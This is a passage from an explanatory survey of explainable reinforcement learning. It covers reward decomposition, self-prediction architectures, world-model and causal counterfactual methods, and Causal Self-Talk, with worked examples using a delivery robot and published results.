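Larger problems need neural networks, and the guarantee no longer holds for these because their random starting weights make the two sides of the equation unequal from the beginning. Yau and colleagues found that the network version still gave similar pictures in Taxi, though the contrasts were noticeably fuzzier. They warn that a faulty map could lead people to think an agent had an intention it did not have, and to "correct" behaviour that was fine. They judge the method suitable for small problems that are easy to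 draw. For larger ones, they suggest recording expected concepts instead of raw states, so that a chess program could explain a move by reporting that it expects the move to lead to a pinned knight.

### Reward decomposition

A more compact record sorts the expected rewards by kind. In the method of Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, the designer splits the reward into named types and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each. The separate values add up to the ordinary Q-value. The delivery robot has three types:

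| | Delivery | Falls | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long corridor | 10 | 0 | −8 | 2 |
| Short corridor | 7.5 | −2.5 | −4 | 1 |
| Difference | +2.5 | +2.5 | −4 | +1 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the bottom row a reward difference explanation. The long corridor is better for deliveries and falls and worse for steps.

Three numbers are easy to read, but some agents have many more. One program that plays the video game Dota 2 has over ten types of reward. The method therefore also computes a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. It adds up the disadvantages of the chosen action, then adds its advantages from the largest down until their sum is greater. The robot's extra steps are a disadvantage of 4, and its advantages in falls and deliveries are 2.5 each, so the explanation needs both. If the penalty for a fall were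 30 points instead of 10, avoiding falls would be worth 7.5. That would be enough to outweigh the extra steps, and the explanation could leave out the deliveries.

A second list shows why every advantage on the first was necessary. The method removes the smallest advantage from the first list, which leaves the robot with 2.5 points, and then finds the smallest set of disadvantages that totals more than 2.5. The extra steps alone are enough, at 4 points. A user would learn that the long corridor loses the robot 4 points in steps, and that the robot accepted this loss in return for both safer walking and more reliable delivery.

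The decomposition would also expose the robot with the wrong odds, because its value for falls in the short corridor would be −5 instead of −2.5. An engineer who knows that a fall has a reward of −10 can work out that the robot expected to fall on half its trips. This only works because every fall has the same reward. If one reward type covered both light bumps and serious falls, a −5 could mean many bumps or a few falls. Separating rewards by type can also make one cause look like two, since the robot's advantages in deliveries and falls both come from avoiding the wet floor.

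The separate values are only useful if they describe what the agent will actually do. An earlier method, HRA, was designed to speed up learning and trains each value as if the agent would then pursue only that type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold, treasure and a monster. In the square below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Its separate values showed why. For every action that did not end the game, they included both the treasure and gold the agent could still fetch, even though taking the treasure would have ended the game.

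Their own version first finds the action with the best total, then updates the value for every type assuming the agent will take that action. They proved that when an agent stores values in tables, each separate value converges to the correct one for the best policy. Over five training runs in Cliffworld, a neural-network version also learned the best policy, and its separate values ended up almost exactly right, while HRA's stayed far off.

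The most useful results came from Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket landing. Designers often add small "shaping" rewards to guide learning, in this case for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. The decomposition showed that these rewards governed almost every choice, even just above the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. The agent landed safely, so its behaviour alone would not have revealed this. In the HRA agent, the researchers also found large positive values for types of reward that could only be negative. They traced these values to small early errors in the training software, which later updates amplified.

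Saulières counts 16 works that explain an action by presenting its expected outcomes as states and 10 that present them as rewards. Many of those 10 use reward decomposition. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) extends reward decomposition to actor-critic agents, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates their value, and uses it to diagnose training failures. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested it on people without AI training in *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals* (2019).

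### Making the choice depend on the prediction

An agent with a belief map would behave the same way if someone deleted the map, because it chooses by Q-values alone. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, therefore make the agent choose by means of the predictions. The designer supplies features that people understand, such as fuel use or damage to a base. One network predicts how much of each feature will accumulate after an action, and a second network, C, turns those predictions into the Q-value:

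Q(s, a) = C(F₁(s, a), F₂(s, a), …, Fₙ(s, a))

The agent then has no other way to get from its observations to its preferences. If the features are the reward types and C adds them up, this becomes reward decomposition. A learned C can also combine features in more complicated ways and use features that carry no reward of their own.

When C is more complicated, each feature's contribution to a preference is harder to work out. Lin and colleagues adapt a technique called integrated gradients, which moves gradually from the rejected action's predictions to the chosen action's and adds up how much of the change in value comes from each feature along the way. Suppose a robot values a job at the chance of completing it times the fee. One job has a chance of 1 and a fee of 10, for a value of 10. Another has a chance of 0.5 and a fee of 6, for a value of 3. The technique attributes 4 points of the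 7-point gap to the better chance and 3 to the higher fee. These contributions always add up to the full gap, which is what Lin and colleagues mean by a sound explanation. They then shorten the list with the minimal sufficient explanation.

Training is circular because the predictions describe the agent's future behaviour, and that behaviour depends on the predictions. Lin and colleagues proved that a table-based version still converges to the best policy if the features are informative enough. They tested the neural network version only by experiment, training each agent ten times. In Lunar Lander and in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the new agents did as well as DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning. The hardest test was Tug of War, a strategy game built on StarCraft II with thousands of possible actions. An agent with 17 features won nearly every game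 by the end of training. A DQN agent with the same network but without the features never learned to play, probably because all its information had to pass through 17 unlabelled numbers.

The explanations exposed faults in two of these agents. The Cart Pole agent pushed left when the cart was near the right edge, but when Lin and colleagues mirrored the situation, it still pushed left, towards the nearby edge. The explanation showed that it was considering the angle of the pole but giving too little weight to the boundary, presumably because it had rarely been near the left edge in training. In Tug of War, an agent facing a large attack in the bottom lane had enough money to defend itself but bought a single building and lost. It had predicted that a bigger purchase would protect the lane, but it preferred the single building because of the damage it expected to do later in the top lane.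 The opponent it trained against had never beaten it with such an attack.

Stein (2021), in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, applies the same principle to a planner. A robot looks for a goal in a building it has only partly seen, and each edge of the explored area is a place it could go next. From camera images, a network estimates three things about each edge: the probability P that the goal lies beyond it, the remaining cost S if it does, and the cost E of exploring and turning back if it doesn't. The expected cost of trying an edge is

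Q = D + P × S + (1 − P) × (E + Q_next)

where D is the distance to the edge and Q_next is the cost of the best remaining option after a failure. The robot picks the lowest Q.

Say a doorway is 5 metres away, with P = 0.8, S = 20 and E = 15, and another route is certain to reach the goal in 30 metres, or in 35 if the robot starts from the doorway. The expected distance if the robot tries the doorway is 5 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (15 + 35) = 31 metres, so it takes the other route. It would have tried the doorway if it had estimated P to be above 0.83. Stein's explanations likewise state which estimates would have to change, and by how much, for the robot to choose differently. To find these changes, the program adjusts the network in small steps until the robot's choice changes, then reports the few estimates that mattered most.

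Stein used the same procedure for training, and a program that knew the shortest route supplied the correct choices. Over 1,000 trials in simulated university buildings, the robot travelled 9.1% less than a planner that learned nothing and treated all unseen space as open. A network trained without the explanation procedure travelled 5.1% less than that planner. In a simpler maze, where a green path marked the way, the reductions were 23.2% and 1.3%. The maze comparison overstates the new procedure's advantage, because Stein deliberately weakened the ordinary training signal there.

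Stein then took the 50 building trials where the robot had done worst compared with the simple planner. For the rest of each trial, the robot kept the changes that an explanation proposed. This succeeded in 37 trials when the explanation used four estimates and in 43 when it used all of them. The average distance fell from 124 to about 93, still longer than the simple planner's 85.

Readable estimates can also mislead. Training rewards the network for good routes, whether or not its probabilities are accurate. Stein acknowledges that to perform well, the planner may need to "cheat" by overstating the chance that an edge leads to the goal, so that it doesn't miss a route. A report of P = 0.8 would then be faithful, since the robot used 0.8 in its decision, but it would not mean that four in five such edges lead to the goal.

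### Influence predictors

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent as it is and train extra models next to it. Each model, called an influence predictor, learns about one source of reward, such as the goal or a flight of stairs. It watches the agent's training and updates by the rule

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

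where r_c is the reward from source c, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The absolute value turns penalties into positive numbers, so U_c measures how strongly a source is felt in a given place, whether it is good or bad.

When a user suggests a different action, the program simulates both courses of action and averages each predictor along each path. A template turns the largest differences into a sentence, for example that going up passes through a region near the stairs and going down "feels safer". The method needs a simulator or world model to produce the two paths, so this part of the explanation can hide an agent's errors, as any simulation can.

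Because the rule takes a maximum, the predictor for a danger predicts as if the agent will head straight for it. HRA went wrong by treating its reward types independently in this way. In the first experiment, the predictors also used a discount factor of 0.5, against 0.99 for the agent, so a danger's influence halved with every step of distance. A high value for the stairs therefore means that the stairs are close, not that the agent expected to fall down them.

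Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked how closely the predictors matched the agent. In a simple grid world, they subtracted each action's negative influences from its positive ones and picked the action with the highest result. This matched the agent's choice 72% of the time, and a classifier trained on the same influences matched it 76% of the time. Where at least one influence was above 0.1 (at least a fifth of the environment), the match was 83%, and at higher thresholds it passed 90%. So the predictors were most reliable near something important. Even there, matching actions are weaker evidence of a close match than matching expectations would be, since two agents can turn left for different reasons.

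The second experiment, a closer check, used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, with 15 predictors for achievements such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. This time the predictors learned from the agent's own play in the same way as its value estimates, which brings them nearer to reward decomposition. Their combined value differed from the agent's own estimate by an average of 3.13% over nine runs, all with the same agent on the same map.

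### When the agent expects each outcome

None of these methods records when an outcome should happen. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate the problem with a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, one after another, or up to reach a treasure chest worth 4 at the end. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up. The numbers are close, but the futures are very different. In their method, the agent predicts a separate reward for each of the next N steps, plus one figure for everything later:

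| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |

The table shows that the rewards are equal before discounting, and that the drone goes down because it gets them sooner. For long tasks, the agent can predict one total for each group of steps instead.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that predicts the probability of named events at each future step. The researchers tested it in a version of Taxi with limited fuel and random traffic jams. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would probably collect its passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would refuel first and collect the passenger from about step 18. In another state, they compared the chosen move, south, with a move east.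 Going south led to a quick delivery but carried about a 50% risk of running out of fuel at step 6. That risk might persuade a designer to raise the penalty for an empty tank.

An agent rarely takes actions it rates poorly, so its ordinary behaviour provides little data about them. Ruggeri and colleagues therefore learn from more exploratory behaviour. Their program estimates how many times an event will occur within one step, two steps and so on, then subtracts each total from the next to get the figure for each step. The mean squared error against exact calculations was below 0.0006 for every event, for both chosen and rejected actions. The worst errors were often larger for rejected actions. For the drop-off, the largest error was 0.12 for chosen actions and 0.44 for rejected ones, so a user asking about a rejected action could occasionally get a badly wrong probability.

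Unlike the drone's predictions, these come from predictors that Ruggeri and colleagues train after the agent has finished learning, using fresh experience of the environment. The predictors learn what will follow from the agent's policy, which may differ from what the agent itself expected. For the robot with the wrong odds, they would predict a 25% chance of a fall, and the engineer would miss the error, just as with a simulator.

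### Using the agent's own world model

A model-based agent already predicts the next state, so it may not need an extra table. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses DreamerV3, which learns a world model from experience and trains its policy inside it. Given an action the user preferred, the model can generate the state the agent would have expected to follow. Because the model learned from the same experience as the policy, its mistakes are likely to be the ones that shaped the agent's behaviour.

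Singh and colleagues think this forward prediction often tells users little they couldn't guess. They add a reverse world model, which takes an action and the state after it and generates the state that should have come before. They train it on the agent's recorded experience, fed in backwards. The generated picture shows how the world would have had to look for the agent to do what the user wanted. In their test, agents had learned to make coffee from odd ingredients in a modified version of Crafter, and the researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object. The picture showed the scene as the agent had learned to expect it, and a user could compare it with the real one to find the change.

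This picture shows a counterfactual state, not a counterfactual outcome. The forward model can predict the outcome, but only as well as it has learned the situation. The researchers had trained their agents on fixed maps where nothing moved so that the agents would fail. Singh and colleagues note that both models may predict poorly in states the agent seldom visited, and that world models tend to forget parts of the environment that the policy doesn't use. Rejected actions often lead to these rarely visited or unused parts of the environment.

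Long predictions are harder still because small errors compound when a model takes its own output as input, which is why Ruggeri and colleagues avoided world models. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that agents using these models succeed only if the model captures what matters for their decisions. The model can omit much else that a user might ask about. The counterfactual world models of Kim and colleagues are a partial solution because they start from what really happened. The researchers found them easier to learn than ordinary world models when the environment is harder to predict than the effects of the agent's own actions.

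### What the designer has to supply

Most of these methods must be in place before training starts, so they can't be used on an agent that is already at work. Towers and colleagues partly worked around this by using trained agents for three Atari games to teach new agents that predict rewards step by step. The new agents came close to their teachers' scores, and the retraining technique can need about a twentieth of the usual experience. However, the explanations describe what the new agent expects, which may differ from what the old agent expected even though the new one learned to copy its behaviour.

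Researchers can also examine a trained agent's value estimates without retraining it. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) took a model-free agent trained on Crafter for 10 billion steps, altered one thing in a state at a time, and recorded how the estimated value changed. A player can only mine a diamond with an iron pickaxe, so an agent that had learned this rule should value a state with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe above states with only one or neither. The agent did so in 95.61% of the states tested, and in 87.67% for the corresponding test with iron, which requires a stone pickaxe.

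The same estimates helped to explain why the agent ended 69% of 10,000 games by walking into lava. The agent lost reward when its health dropped, but lava ended the game without a penalty. Just before it stepped in, its food, water or energy was almost always low, and in 72% of cases the estimated value of the state was negative, meaning that the agent expected to lose reward by carrying on. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped doing this and got better at the two hardest tasks. Their method shows what raises or lowers the agent's estimate, but people still have to guess which expected outcome explains it.

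People also have to choose the features, reward types or events. Lin and colleagues argue that this work is worthwhile wherever explanations matter. They say that many environments already have suitable variables, and that without them an explanation can only highlight parts of an image and leave users to interpret it. But designers can only name outcomes they have thought of, which is a problem for oversight, and Taylor and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every kind of misbehaviour in advance. If the delivery robot also scraped the walls of the long corridor, and nobody had attached a reward to scraping, its decomposed values would still be 10, 0 and −8.

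## Answering with a model of causes and effects

Simulations and reports of expected rewards can show how two courses of action differ, but people have to work out why for themselves. Researchers who favour causal models think an explanation must identify what caused the outcomes to differ, because that is what people want to know. The answer therefore has to come from a model that links causes to effects.

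In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and two colleagues base this argument on cognitive science. People build mental models of what causes what, and they explain an event by thinking about how it could have gone differently. The researchers therefore give the explaining program a causal model too.

### Action influence models

Madumal and colleagues' method is for model-free agents. A designer first draws a graph, which they call an action influence model. Its nodes are quantities that people understand, and its arrows run from causes to effects. Each arrow is labeled with an action, because the influence exists only when the agent takes that action. The chains of arrows end at whatever earns reward.

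Their main example is StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. In a simplified version, the agent can build a supply depot, build a barracks, train soldiers or attack. The graph has nine variables, including the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks, soldiers, destroyed enemy units and destroyed enemy buildings. For example, the numbers of depots and barracks affect the number of soldiers, but only when the agent trains soldiers.

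The graph gives only the direction of each influence. To learn its size, a program records every step of the agent's training and fits an equation for each pair of a variable and an action that affects it. After a step in which the agent built a depot, the program updates only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

To answer "why A?", the program sets the variables to their current values and follows the arrows from the action to the reward. Long chains could overwhelm people, so the program keeps only the first thing the action changes and the last things before the reward. To answer "why not B?", it builds a second chain for the action the user has in mind and reports only the differences between the two chains.

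In the paper's example, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks. The agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 soldiers. The program works out that the agent would have built a barracks if it had 3 depots and everything else were the same. A template turns this into the answer that the agent wanted more depots so it could destroy more enemy units and buildings.

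The 3 in this answer belongs to a counterfactual state in which the agent would have chosen the barracks. A user still doesn't learn how the battle would have gone with a third barracks. The paper's formal definition describes running the equations forward from the rejected action, which would give a counterfactual outcome, but in the worked example the number of barracks stays at 2 and only the number of depots changes.

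Madumal and colleagues checked the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action in six environments. The program predicted that the agent would act on whichever variable was furthest from its predicted value. With linear equations, it was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft, 83.8% in a pole-balancing task, and 68% to 70% in three other tasks. Accuracy fell to 56.9% for a walking robot with continuous actions, which the method can't handle properly. The StarCraft result is good, but it measures only how well the program predicts the agent's actions. A program could correctly predict that the agent will build a depot and still be wrong about what would have happened if the agent had built a barracks.

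### What would have happened this time

An action influence model leaves chance out by fixing every variable at its current value. Chance is what separates the robot's prediction for the short corridor, 1, from what would have happened on the day, 6. A full structural causal model includes it. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give the standard definition, in which every variable Xᵢ has an equation

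Xᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

PAᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes (its "parents" in the graph) and Uᵢ for random noise. Once the noise has a value, nothing else is left to chance. For the delivery robot, the only noise is a number U, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that settles the state of the floor:

- Wet = yes if U is below 0.25
- Fall = yes if Route is short and Wet is yes
- Delivery = yes if Fall is no
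- Steps = 4 if Route is short, 8 if it is long
- Score = 10 for a delivery, −10 for a fall, minus Steps

The robot took the long corridor, and someone later found that the short one had been dry. Working out what would have happened if the robot had taken the short corridor takes three steps, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl named abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the noise from what was observed. The floor was dry, so U was at least 0.25.
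2. Change the action. Replace the rule by which the robot picks its route with "Route = short", and leave every other equation alone.
3. Recompute. The floor is still dry, so the robot delivers in 4 steps and scores 10 − 4 = 6.

Without the first step, U could still be anything, so the calculation averages 6 and −14 over dry and wet floors and returns 1, which is the Q-value. Oberst and Sontag call the distribution behind the 1 interventional because it describes what an action would do, and the distribution behind the 6 counterfactual because it describes what would have happened in a particular past case. An ordinary simulation also skips the first step, since it draws new random values for every run.

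The answer depends on what the investigator has found out, so two investigators with different evidence can give different answers without either making a mistake. If nobody had inspected the short corridor, the best answer would still be 1, because the robot's trip down the long corridor gave no information about the short one. If, based on a cleaner's log, the chance of a wet floor that morning was 60%, the answer would be 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × (−14) = −6.

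### Different models that fit the same data

The robot's case is easy because someone can look at the floor. Usually nobody observes the noise, and then even unlimited data may not determine the answer.

Take a newer robot that can cross the short corridor fast or slowly. Over thousands of trips, it falls on 25% of the fast ones and 10% of the slow ones, and nobody records why. Today it went fast and fell. Would it have delivered if it had gone slowly? Every trip must be one of four kinds, depending on what would happen at each speed, and the records allow more than one mix:

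| Kind of trip | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Falls at either speed | 10% | 0% |
| Falls only when fast | 15% | 25% |
| Falls only when slow | 0% | 10% |
| Falls at neither speed | 75% | 65% |
| **All falls when fast** | 25% | 25% |
| **All falls when slow** | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance that today's trip would have succeeded slowly** | 60% | 100% |

In Model A, the robot slips on water at either speed, but going slowly keeps it from falling on the milder days. In Model B, it slips only when it goes fast, and when it goes slowly an automatic door sometimes knocks it over. Both models match the records exactly. More trips would not show which model is right, because the robot can't make the same trip at both speeds. An engineer would have to find out what causes the falls.

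Oberst and Sontag point out that this problem remains even when the transition probabilities are fully known. It affects anyone, including courts, who asks what would have happened in a particular case where chance played a part. In a malpractice case, for example, the patient has to show that the injury would not have happened without the doctor's error.

### The Gumbel-Max model

One response is to add an assumption that picks out a single model. With two possible outcomes, researchers often assume monotonicity. Under this assumption, an action that makes an outcome less likely overall never causes it in a case where the other action would have avoided it. Going slowly makes falls less likely, so monotonicity rules out trips where a fall would happen only at the slow speed. That leaves Model A, which gives an answer of 60%.

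Oberst and Sontag wanted a similar rule for more than two outcomes. Their example has four possible next states. The action taken leads to them with probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and the alternative with probabilities of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. A simple causal model gives each state a segment of the line from 0 to 1, as long as its probability, and picks a point at random. If state 2 happened, the point was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, the same point gives state 3 if the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but state 4 if they are in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, even though both orders reproduce all the probabilities.

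Outcome 3 is an odd answer here, because switching actions made it less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. If outcome i happened, the alternative action could have led to a different outcome j only if

p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

where p is a probability under the action taken and p′ is the probability under the alternative. In the example, the ratio is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4. The alternative would therefore have led to outcome 2 or outcome 4. With only two possible outcomes, stability implies monotonicity.

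They then give a causal model that always meets this condition. Each possible outcome j gets a score,

log pⱼ + gⱼ

and the outcome with the highest score happens. The noise terms gⱼ are independent random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, a choice that makes each outcome win with exactly its probability pⱼ. To answer a counterfactual question, the program draws many sets of noise that would have produced what was observed, swaps in the probabilities for the other action, and counts how often each outcome wins. Since this works with any set of probabilities, designers can add it to a transition model they already have.

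Oberst and Sontag tested the model on a simple simulation of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They estimated how a learned policy, which chose among three treatments, would have done with 1,000 simulated patients whom another policy had treated. Two standard methods rated the learned policy above the original one, although it was worse. On average, the Gumbel-Max counterfactuals overestimated it just as much. But the model also made a prediction for each patient, and 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the learned policy.

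A doctor could check these cases against the patients' charts. In one case, the learned policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The researchers had deliberately withheld data on glucose and diabetes from the learned model. The model had learned that patients usually go home when their other vital signs are normal and treatment stops, so it predicted a quick discharge. The counterfactual was wrong, but it revealed the error behind the policy, because the policy had been trained in the same model that produced the prediction.

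### Searching for a better sequence of actions

People reviewing a bad result often want to know which decisions, if changed, would have helped, rather than how one particular alternative would have turned out. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) search for the best alternative sequence that differs from the real one in at most k actions. They use the Gumbel-Max model to infer the noise at each step from what happened, which gives transition probabilities specific to that episode.

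The search works backwards from the end. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest average reward obtainable from state s with r steps left and up to c changes still allowed. It is the larger of two quantities:

- keep the real action a: R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c)
- switch to the best other action b: R(s, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, b) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

R is the immediate reward, P is the counterfactual probability of reaching s′, and the sums run over all next states. When c is 0, only the first option is left. The number of operations grows with n²mTk, for n states, m actions, T steps and k changes. With 5 states, 11 actions, 20 steps and 3 changes, that is about 16,500 operations. Checking the alternative sequences one by one would mean going through over a million of them.

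Tsirtsis and colleagues used data from 73 people who had up to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. Each state was a level of severity, and each action was the theme the therapist chose for the session. Allowing the method to change up to three actions per patient improved the predicted result by more than 3% for only about a fifth of the patients, which suggests that most therapists had chosen well. For one patient the improvement was 9.5%. The method repeatedly proposed replacing sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, starting when the patient began to get worse. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial thought this was sensible, since restructuring is very hard when symptoms are severe.

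Such suggestions rely on hindsight, because the search uses noise inferred from what happened later, which the therapist could not have known. A better sequence therefore doesn't show that the therapist chose badly. Tsirtsis and colleagues also stress that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on the causal model they chose.

### Giving a range instead of one answer

Counterfactual stability is an assumption that data can't test, and the Gumbel-Max model adds more such assumptions. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) give a small example where they find the model's answer unreasonable. An agent moved from state 0 to state 1, although it had a 30% chance of moving to state 2. Had it started in state 1 instead, it would normally have a 60% chance of moving to state 2, but the Gumbel-Max model raises this to 65%.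 They argue that if the agent could have reached a state but did not, that state should not become more likely in the counterfactual.

They calculate the lowest and highest probability that any compatible causal model allows, instead of picking one model. For the two-speed robot, with no further assumptions, the chance that a slow trip would also have ended in a fall is between 0% and 40%, so the chance of a delivery is between 60% and 100%. The Gumbel-Max answer, 60%, is the low end of that range.

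Earlier methods found such ranges by considering every kind of case, like the four kinds of trip in the table. The number of kinds equals the number of states raised to the power of the number of states times the number of actions. For a grid of 16 squares with 4 moves, that is 16⁶⁴, or about 10⁷⁷. Lally and colleagues proved that the limits of the ranges reduce to short formulas. Their program ran 4 to 251 times faster than the Gumbel-Max method in five test environments.

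Without assumptions, the range can run from 0 to 1, and wide ranges compound over many steps. They therefore keep stability and add a rule, based on their objection to the 65%, that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual, and failing to observe a possible outcome can't make it more likely. In their small example, this narrows the range to exactly 60%. Users can drop either assumption where it doesn't fit. Even with both assumptions, the average width was 0.55 in a very random grid world, where many questions can't be answered, and 0.08 in a more predictable version.

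They then looked for the actions that would do best if the least favourable causal model were true. On this measure, their policies beat Gumbel-Max policies in all five environments, with an average of 1,660 against −85 in the sepsis simulation. Their policies were bound to score higher because the method maximises this measure, but the size of the gap shows how badly advice based on one assumed causal model can turn out if another model is true.

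Computing these ranges still requires known transition probabilities. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) also allow for probabilities estimated from limited data. They search for the fewest changes to the agent's actions that would have reached a target under every remaining possibility. In one run, an agent in a grid walked into a fire. Changing one move would have avoided the fire on most counterfactual paths, but none of the paths reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% of them did. The Gumbel-Max model often underestimated how many changes were needed.

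The researchers relate these minimal changes to the idea of an actual cause. Roughly, a set of an agent's actions caused an outcome if changing all of them, while keeping its other actions the same, would have changed the outcome, and changing only some of them would not have. A supervisor can therefore use the search to find out which of the agent's decisions caused the outcome.

### Finding causes without a graph

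Drawing a causal graph is hardest where many agents react to one another, as on a road. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue against using one there in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, because a graph that covered every relevant influence would be hard to read, could become too large to compute with, and would need frequent rebuilding as traffic changed. An earlier system of Gyevnar's represented a self-driving car's decisions as a network of probabilities. He writes in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems via Conversations and Explanations* (2024), a summary of his doctoral work, that the system's explanations were too high-level.

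The newer system, CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent Systems), needs only a program that can simulate what might happen next. It follows Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas's psychological theory that people pick causes by imagining worlds similar to the real one and noticing which features occur together with the outcome. A feature counts as a strong cause if it is present whenever the outcome occurs and absent whenever it doesn't.

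In one of the driving scenarios, another vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving car and slows down to turn right. The car changes lanes, and a passenger asks why. CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 ways the traffic could have developed from there. The car changes lanes in some of these simulations but not others.

CEMA looks for two kinds of cause in these worlds. To find the car's purpose, it compares the average rewards with and without the lane change. Travel time differs most, so its first answer is that changing lanes will shorten the trip. To find causes in the surroundings, it describes each world by yes-or-no features, such as whether the other vehicle is slower than the car, and trains a simple statistical model, logistic regression, to predict the lane change from them. It treats the features with the largest weights as the causes. When the passenger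 asks why changing lanes is faster, CEMA answers that the other vehicle is slower and is braking.

Gyevnar and colleagues found that the causes CEMA identified agreed with experts' explanations in all four scenarios they tried. CEMA still identified the right causes when they added traffic until there were 20 vehicles and 180 features, most of them irrelevant. They also had people rate the explanations. A later system, AXIS, connects this kind of simulation to a language model.

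Ranking causes by correlation has weaknesses that these four scenarios may not reveal. If other drivers react to the car, a vehicle behind may brake because the car changed lanes, so its braking would correlate with the lane change without causing it. The ranking can also miss a reason that stays constant. The delivery robot can't see the floor, so it takes the long corridor in every simulated world, wet or dry. The state of the floor doesn't correlate with the choice, even though the risk of a wet floor is the robot's only reason for it. To find that reason, the simulations would have to vary the probability of a wet floor.

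CEMA also skips the first of Pearl's three steps for everything after the moment it returns to. It keeps the history up to that moment and simulates what follows with new random draws. Its answers therefore describe what tends to accompany the car's decision, but don't establish what would have happened on that particular drive.

### The designer's graph and the agent's

An action influence model comes from a designer, and the agent may not represent the world that way. The StarCraft agent is model-free, so it may have nothing like an equation linking depots to soldiers. The program also fits its equations to what happened in the game, not to what the agent expected, so they would miss an agent's false belief, just as a simulator does.

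Anything the designer leaves out of the graph will also be missing from the explanations, and a user who sees a neat chain of causes has no reason to suspect that a link is missing.

Madumal and colleagues list the need for a ready-made graph as a weakness of their method. They argue, however, that the graph only needs to be an approximation good enough for explanations, and that stating which way causes run is much easier than modelling the whole environment. The directions can also be tested against data. This argument is persuasive for a game with nine variables, but less so for an agent that works on the open web, where nobody could list the relevant variables in advance.

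An investigator who asks what would have happened in a particular case needs to know the causes in the world, but a supervisor looking for an agent's false belief needs the agent's own model. Learning the causal graph is one way to get closer to the agent's model. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) train a model that discovers the causal structure without being given one, then explain an action by the chain of effects that leads from it to reward. They report that the model is also accurate enough for the agent to learn from. An agent that learns from the model will share its errors, so the explanation can reveal them. The designer still supplies the variables in a learned graph.

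CEMA takes its alternative worlds largely from the car's own predictions about other drivers, so it too can repeat the car's mistakes. Some theorists have proved that sufficiently capable agents must have learned a model of their environment, but that model need not resemble one a designer would draw.

### Training an agent to rely on its own report

Another reply is to make the agent's behaviour depend on the explanation. In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) start from the decoder, a common tool that uses a small network trained to translate an agent's internal state into something readable. A decoder can show that the agent has some information, but not that the agent uses it. They therefore ask for causal faithfulness, which they test by editing the belief stated in the report. The agent should then act on the edited belief.

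An agent that is fed its own report learns to ignore it, because its memory already holds the same information. In Causal Self-Talk, the training program sometimes resets the agent's memory to an earlier point and leaves it only the current report. The agent then has to write reports that will be useful to it after a reset, and learn to act on them.

Roy and colleagues tested this in a virtual house where the agent had to find one of four identical ducks by its name, such as "dax". The agent reported which room it believed each duck was in. The researchers then replaced its report with a false one that put the duck in a random room, and checked whether the agent went there. When they only fed the reports back to the agent, it followed the false ones barely more often than chance. After Causal Self-Talk, it followed them far more often. The effect was weaker when the reports were sentences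 than when they were simple codes.

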